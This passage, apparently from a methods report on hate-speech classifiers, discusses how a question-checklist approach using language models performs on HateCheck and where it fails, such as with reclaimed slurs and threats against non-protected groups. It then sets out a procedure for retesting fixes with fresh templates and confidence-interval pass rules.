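| Stormfront, posts from a white supremacist forum | 3 of 8 |

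However, the checklist avoided some severe failures. The Mistral model fine-tuned on HateXplain had an AUC of 0.524 on HateCheck, close to guessing, while the checklist with the same model and training dataset reached 0.947.

None of this directly shows that the checklist reduces flips. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how much hate a deployed version would miss. The study also gives no separate results for HateCheck's quoted or negated hate.

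A flip test could also expose weaknesses in the trees. They rely most on the answers about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement, and very little on whether the target is protected. This is probably because hostile posts in the training data usually have protected targets, which makes the question about protection seem redundant. The question about threats covers any group, so a sincere "Death to all capitalists" could get the same answers as a threat against [GROUP].

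Reclaimed slurs are another risk, since the checklist has no question about whether the speaker belongs to the group. In one example, the checklist flagged a post that used a slur reclaimed by Black speakers and called people dirty. Annotators had labeled the post "not hateful", which the study treats as an error. But the writer may have been using the word for people in their own community, in which case the annotators were right.

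The checklist also needs ten model calls per text, which took between 0.2 and 2.7 seconds on one graphics card, depending on the model. But it lets a developer see which answer changed after an edit. If adding a condemned threat flips the label and the answer about endorsement changes to "yes", the developer knows which prompt to fix.

### How to retest

A remedy can fit the texts that revealed the problem without fixing the problem itself, so the retest needs new ones. The procedure is:

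1. **Set the pass rule.** Before running anything, decide how large an excess flip rate and how much additional missed hate are acceptable.
2. **Write fresh templates.** Use writers who haven't seen the old texts or the new training data. Include at least one kind of text that the remedy didn't cover, such as negated hate if the training added only quoted hate.
3. **Reword each element.** Use several new threats, swear words and quotation frames.
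4. **Write new matched controls and have people label everything.**
5. **Write the companion hateful texts.** Some should contain the same threats with the writer's approval, and others should express hate without any slur, threat or swear word.
6. **Add ordinary posts.** These can reveal damage like that caused by training on HateCheck.
7. **Run the old and new versions on the same texts.** Calculate flip rates from harmless originals that both versions label correctly.

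The pass rule should use confidence intervals as well as averages. Suppose a team tests three hypothetical remedies on 400 harmless and 400 hateful texts, all independent of one another. A remedy passes only if the whole 95% interval is below 5 percentage points for the excess flip rate and below 3 percentage points for the additional hate missed.

| Remedy | Excess flip rate, in points | Additional hate missed, in points | Result |
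|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 (0.0 to 3.0) | 0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) | Passes |
| B | 1.5 (0.0 to 3.0) | 7.0 (4.3 to 9.7) | Fails |
| C | 3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | 0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) | Doesn't pass yet |

Remedies A and B have the same excess flip rate, but B misses much more hate. C's average is low enough, but its interval extends just past the limit, so the team needs a larger test to decide. The limits depend on the use. A platform that removes posts automatically might need a lower flip rate than one that sends them to human reviewers.

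If a remedy fails, the developers will want to read the errors and try again. Once they have read the errors, that set of texts is no longer an independent test, because any further change may fit those particular sentences. The testers should therefore write several sets at the start and release only one after each attempt.
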